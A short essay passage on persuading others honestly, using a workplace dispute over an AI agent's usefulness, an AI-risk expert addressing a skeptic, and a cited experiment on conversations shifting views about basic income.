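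### When the persuader is wrong

Samir wanted to change Ingrid's mind, but before the test nobody knew which of them was right. Any question he might ask her also applies to him. He may not have done a routine task without AI for a year, so he may have forgotten how long one takes. He may have praised the agent to their manager. He might call five successes bad luck and 15 successes proof, although the table shows that the bad result is stronger evidence than the good one.

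The same applies to a concerned expert who wants to convince a risk skeptic. She should be able to state the case against alarm as its supporters would, and to name something that would lower her estimate of the risk. If she can't think of a fact the skeptic doesn't already know, she is left with stories and appeals to feeling, which did little to change conspiracy beliefs. She should also ask whether the skeptic knows something she doesn't.

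Changing an expert's mind wouldn't show that the persuader was right. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation argued against whatever each participant believed. It moved supporters of basic income 0.42 standard deviations against the policy and opponents 0.22 standard deviations toward it.
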